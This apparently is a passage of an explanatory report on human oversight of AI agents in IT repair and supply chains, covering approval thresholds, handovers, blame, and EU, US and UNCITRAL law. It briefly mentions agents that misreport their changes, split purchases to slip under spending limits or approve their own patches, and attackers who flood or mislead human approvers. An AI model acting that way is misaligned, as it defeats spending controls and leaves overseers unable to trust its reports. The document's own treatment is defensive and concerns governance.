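| What the person must see | The action's effects, the evidence for it and how to undo it | The same, plus the reason for the exception | The full log, the state before and after, and the later outcome |

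Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Approving all of them would take ten hours, so one person couldn't do it carefully in a normal shift. If the agent passes on 5% of the changes and each takes 15 minutes, supervision takes two and a half hours. Reviewing a random 20 changes afterwards, at five minutes each, takes an hour and 40 minutes. That review has only a 10% chance of including any particular bad change. But if the agent makes the same mistake once a day, the chance of finding it within 20 working days is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. (These numbers are invented.)

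In Yan's study, standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but total supervision time, including time spent setting the rules, was not reliably lower. The rules might save more time for a company that runs the same agent for a year, provided they settle most cases instead of sending them back to a person.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Microsoft favours escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions. It also cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often. If an agent escalates only some actions, people also need a way to step in unasked, because the agent may not recognise its own mistake. Attackers could also exploit the person who approves actions, for example by flooding them with approval prompts or making a harmful action look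 harmless in the summary.

A person can judge an agent's action only with the right information, which *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes may lie outside the action itself. "Cancel order for 1,800 parts" looks routine unless the approval prompt also shows that the order covers a shortage starting on day 14. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. People may pay more attention to a plan than to single commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Attention can't explain the whole gap, though, because most permission prompts are for harmless commands, while people can dislike a plan for many reasons.

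A company can combine the three methods. It might require approval before the agent books a flight or deletes data, supervise reversible changes by exception, and check a sample of everything each week. Pogna treats clear escalation thresholds and trained staff as preconditions for using agents in supply chains. To choose the thresholds, a company makes the same cost comparison as when it decides whether the agent should act alone.

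### What a handover should contain

When an agent does call a person, that person starts without the picture that Bainbridge's operators spent 15 to 30 minutes building. A good handover shortens that time. In the late-shipment example, it might read as follows:

- The problem: the supplier's email moves the shipment from day 10 to day 22. The carrier hasn't confirmed this.
- Changes so far: at 10:05 the agent reserved 400 parts for the hospital. A planner can release them at no cost. No customer has received a message.
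- Other options: the company's second plant has no spare parts. Nobody has asked whether the supplier can split the delivery.
- Still running: the agent has stopped making changes. The surplus-stock agent is still active and could cancel a new order.
- The decision: book 1,800 parts by air for $10,800? The quote expires at 16:00, and stock runs out at the end of day 13.

If the planner needs half an hour to check this, the agent has to call by 15:30. If it keeps trying until 15:55, the planner won't have enough time to check, and the agent will in effect have made the decision itself.

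After failed repairs, the list of changes matters most. An engineer needs to know the system's state both before the agent's first action and now, or it will be impossible to separate the symptoms of the original fault from those the agent caused. Software outside the agent should record the changes, because the agent may misreport them. That software should also block further changes by the agent until the engineer allows them, which would prevent the fight that Hochstein imagines.

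A well-written handover can also mislead. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes an engineer who fixates on the agent's confident diagnosis of a common fault and overlooks an uncommon one. The handover should therefore include evidence against the agent's explanation and links to the original data.

### Who gets the blame inside the company?

In Allspaw's hypothetical example, a company introduces an agent to end incidents faster and rewards speed. Experienced engineers check the agent's answers against their own knowledge of the system, but nobody gives them time for this or recognises it as work. Newer engineers, who never built up that knowledge, rely on the agent. When a wrong repair makes an incident worse, the company blames the engineer for not verifying it first.

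Amazon's account of the disputed AWS outage in December 2025 somewhat resembles this, since the company called it user error. That may be correct, but a company that ends every investigation at "the engineer approved it" won't learn why the agent proposed the action or why the approver missed the problem. A company that expects its staff to check 20 diagnoses a day, at ten minutes each, has to free more than three hours for the job. Someone also needs the authority to stop the agent without asking whether that will hurt the team's response times.

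### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Most repair agents probably fall outside the category. The Act's explanatory recitals describe a safety component as something that directly protects physical infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in cloud data centres. An agent that manages such alarms could well qualify, while one that restarts web servers or reschedules parts for a factory probably would not. Components used only for cybersecurity are also excluded. The boundary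 is untested, and an agent with access to both web servers and cooling equipment would be hard to classify.

For systems in the category, the company using the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let these people override or stop it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. Anthropic's results suggest that awareness alone may do little.

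Two other EU laws already apply and don't depend on whether a company uses AI. The NIS2 directive, which member states put into effect through national laws, covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, food and digital infrastructure. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Both require reports of serious incidents:

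| | NIS2: significant incidents | DORA: major ICT incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first notice |
| Final report | Within a month of the fuller report | Within a month of the latest interim report |

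An outage can be reportable whether an attacker, an engineer or an agent caused it. A company can't avoid the duty to report by showing that its agent acted alone or ended the outage before staff knew about it. It is less clear when a company "becomes aware" of an incident that only its agent has detected. If the agent finds the fault at 02:00 and staff hear of it at 09:00, a regulator might argue that seven of the 24 hours have already gone. The safe course is to have the agent notify a person about any incident that might be reportable, even if it needs no help with the repair. The agent should also save the evidence before it restarts anything, because the final report has to cover the cause.

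DORA goes further than NIS2 on changes to IT systems. Financial firms must ensure that all changes are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". Detailed rules under DORA require those who approve a change to be independent of those who develop and carry it out. Firms can make emergency changes under special procedures, but must document and reassess them afterwards. An agent that writes, approves and applies its own patch would be hard to reconcile with these rules. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept a runbook that managers approved in advance, or an approval by separate software. Under DORA, a firm's management body is ultimately responsible for managing these risks, so it can't pass that responsibility to the agent's vendor.

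### Financial records in the United States

An agent that repairs a shortage changes orders, stock and accounts. In the United States, the Securities Exchange Act requires companies with publicly traded securities to keep accurate books and internal accounting controls. The controls must give reasonable assurance that employees and systems carry out transactions and gain access to assets only with management's "general or specific authorization". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting each year and, at larger companies, requires an outside auditor to examine them.

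The law doesn't require a person to approve each transaction. A standing rule that lets an agent spend up to $15,000 on emergency freight could count as general authorisation, and the $10,800 flight would fall within it. A planner's approval of that flight would be specific authorisation. Neither would allow an agent to split a $30,000 purchase into three orders to stay under the limit, even if every entry in the accounts were accurate.

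The same agent can order different amounts in identical situations, so it is hard to say how a company would demonstrate that the agent's judgment is a reliable control. Human approval poses a similar problem when it becomes habitual, because a log of clicks doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the orders. Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by enforcing spending limits in ordinary software, which auditors already know how to test.

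### Does an agent's order bind the company?

In most of the United States, a company can't escape a contract merely because its software made the deal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without review by an individual. Such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing. The official comments compare the program to a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. The comments also allow for programs that act autonomously, and leave it to courts to adapt the law to them.

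Suppose the purchasing agent orders 18,000 parts by air instead of 1,800. UETA can let individuals avoid being bound by a mistake they make while dealing with another party's electronic agent, but this doesn't help a company whose own agent made the mistake. The company would have to rely on the general law of mistake, where it often matters whether the supplier knew or should have known that something was wrong. An order ten times the usual size might be enough to alert the supplier, but one for 2,500 parts probably wouldn't.

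The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that covers this situation. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and an enacting country can change the text.

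Neither text settles what a company should "reasonably expect" from a language model. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. It upheld the contracts after asking what the programmer of the winning side's software had known when he wrote it. That test works for a program that always does the same thing with the same inputs. But no programmer decides in advance that a language model will order 18,000 parts, so a court would have to consider something else, perhaps the agent's instructions, its limits and the company's earlier experience with it.

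A company can reduce the risk now by agreeing with its suppliers that any order above a certain size needs separate confirmation. Under UETA, a buyer that followed the agreed procedure can avoid the effect of a mistaken order if the supplier skipped a check that would have revealed the error.

An agent's order may bind the company using it even when the model's developer is at fault. Whether the company can recover its loss from the developer or vendor depends largely on their contract. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. This is a proposal, not existing law, and it responds mainly to incidents in which AI companies ran the agents themselves. A repair agent is a harder case because the developer supplies the model, while the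 customer chooses the agent's permissions, goals and human supervisor.
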